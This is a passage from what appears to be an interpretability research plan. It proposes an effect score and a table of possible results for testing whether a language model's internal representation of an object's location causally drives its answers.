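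Let $d$ be the log odds of the coat version's answer over the desk version's, averaged over the three questions whose answers differ. The same kind of measure that Marks and Tegmark used for truth directions then gives the effect of an edit:

$$S = \frac{d_{\text{edited}} - d_{\text{desk}}}{d_{\text{coat}} - d_{\text{desk}}}$$

A score of 1 means the edit had the same average effect as rewriting the word. Researchers should also report each question separately, because a large effect on one could hide a lack of effect on the others.

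| Result | What it counts against |
|---|---|
| Replacing whole activations leaves the answers unchanged | The model storing a location it can use after the word "desk"; it probably looks back at the word |
| Whole activations change the answers, but the location subspace doesn't, although later layers show the new location | The model using this representation for these questions |
| Only "Where is the letter?" changes | One representation of location that serves several questions |
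| The random or "bureau" edit works as well, or the answer about the brother changes | An effect specific to location |
| The location subspace has more effect than whole activations, or its effect disappears when later neurons stay in their normal ranges | The edit working through a pathway the model normally uses |

A null result is stronger evidence when the final test includes more passages. If the location edit changes the answers in none of 100 passages, the true success rate for similar passages is probably below 3 percent. With 20 passages, it could be as high as 14 percent.
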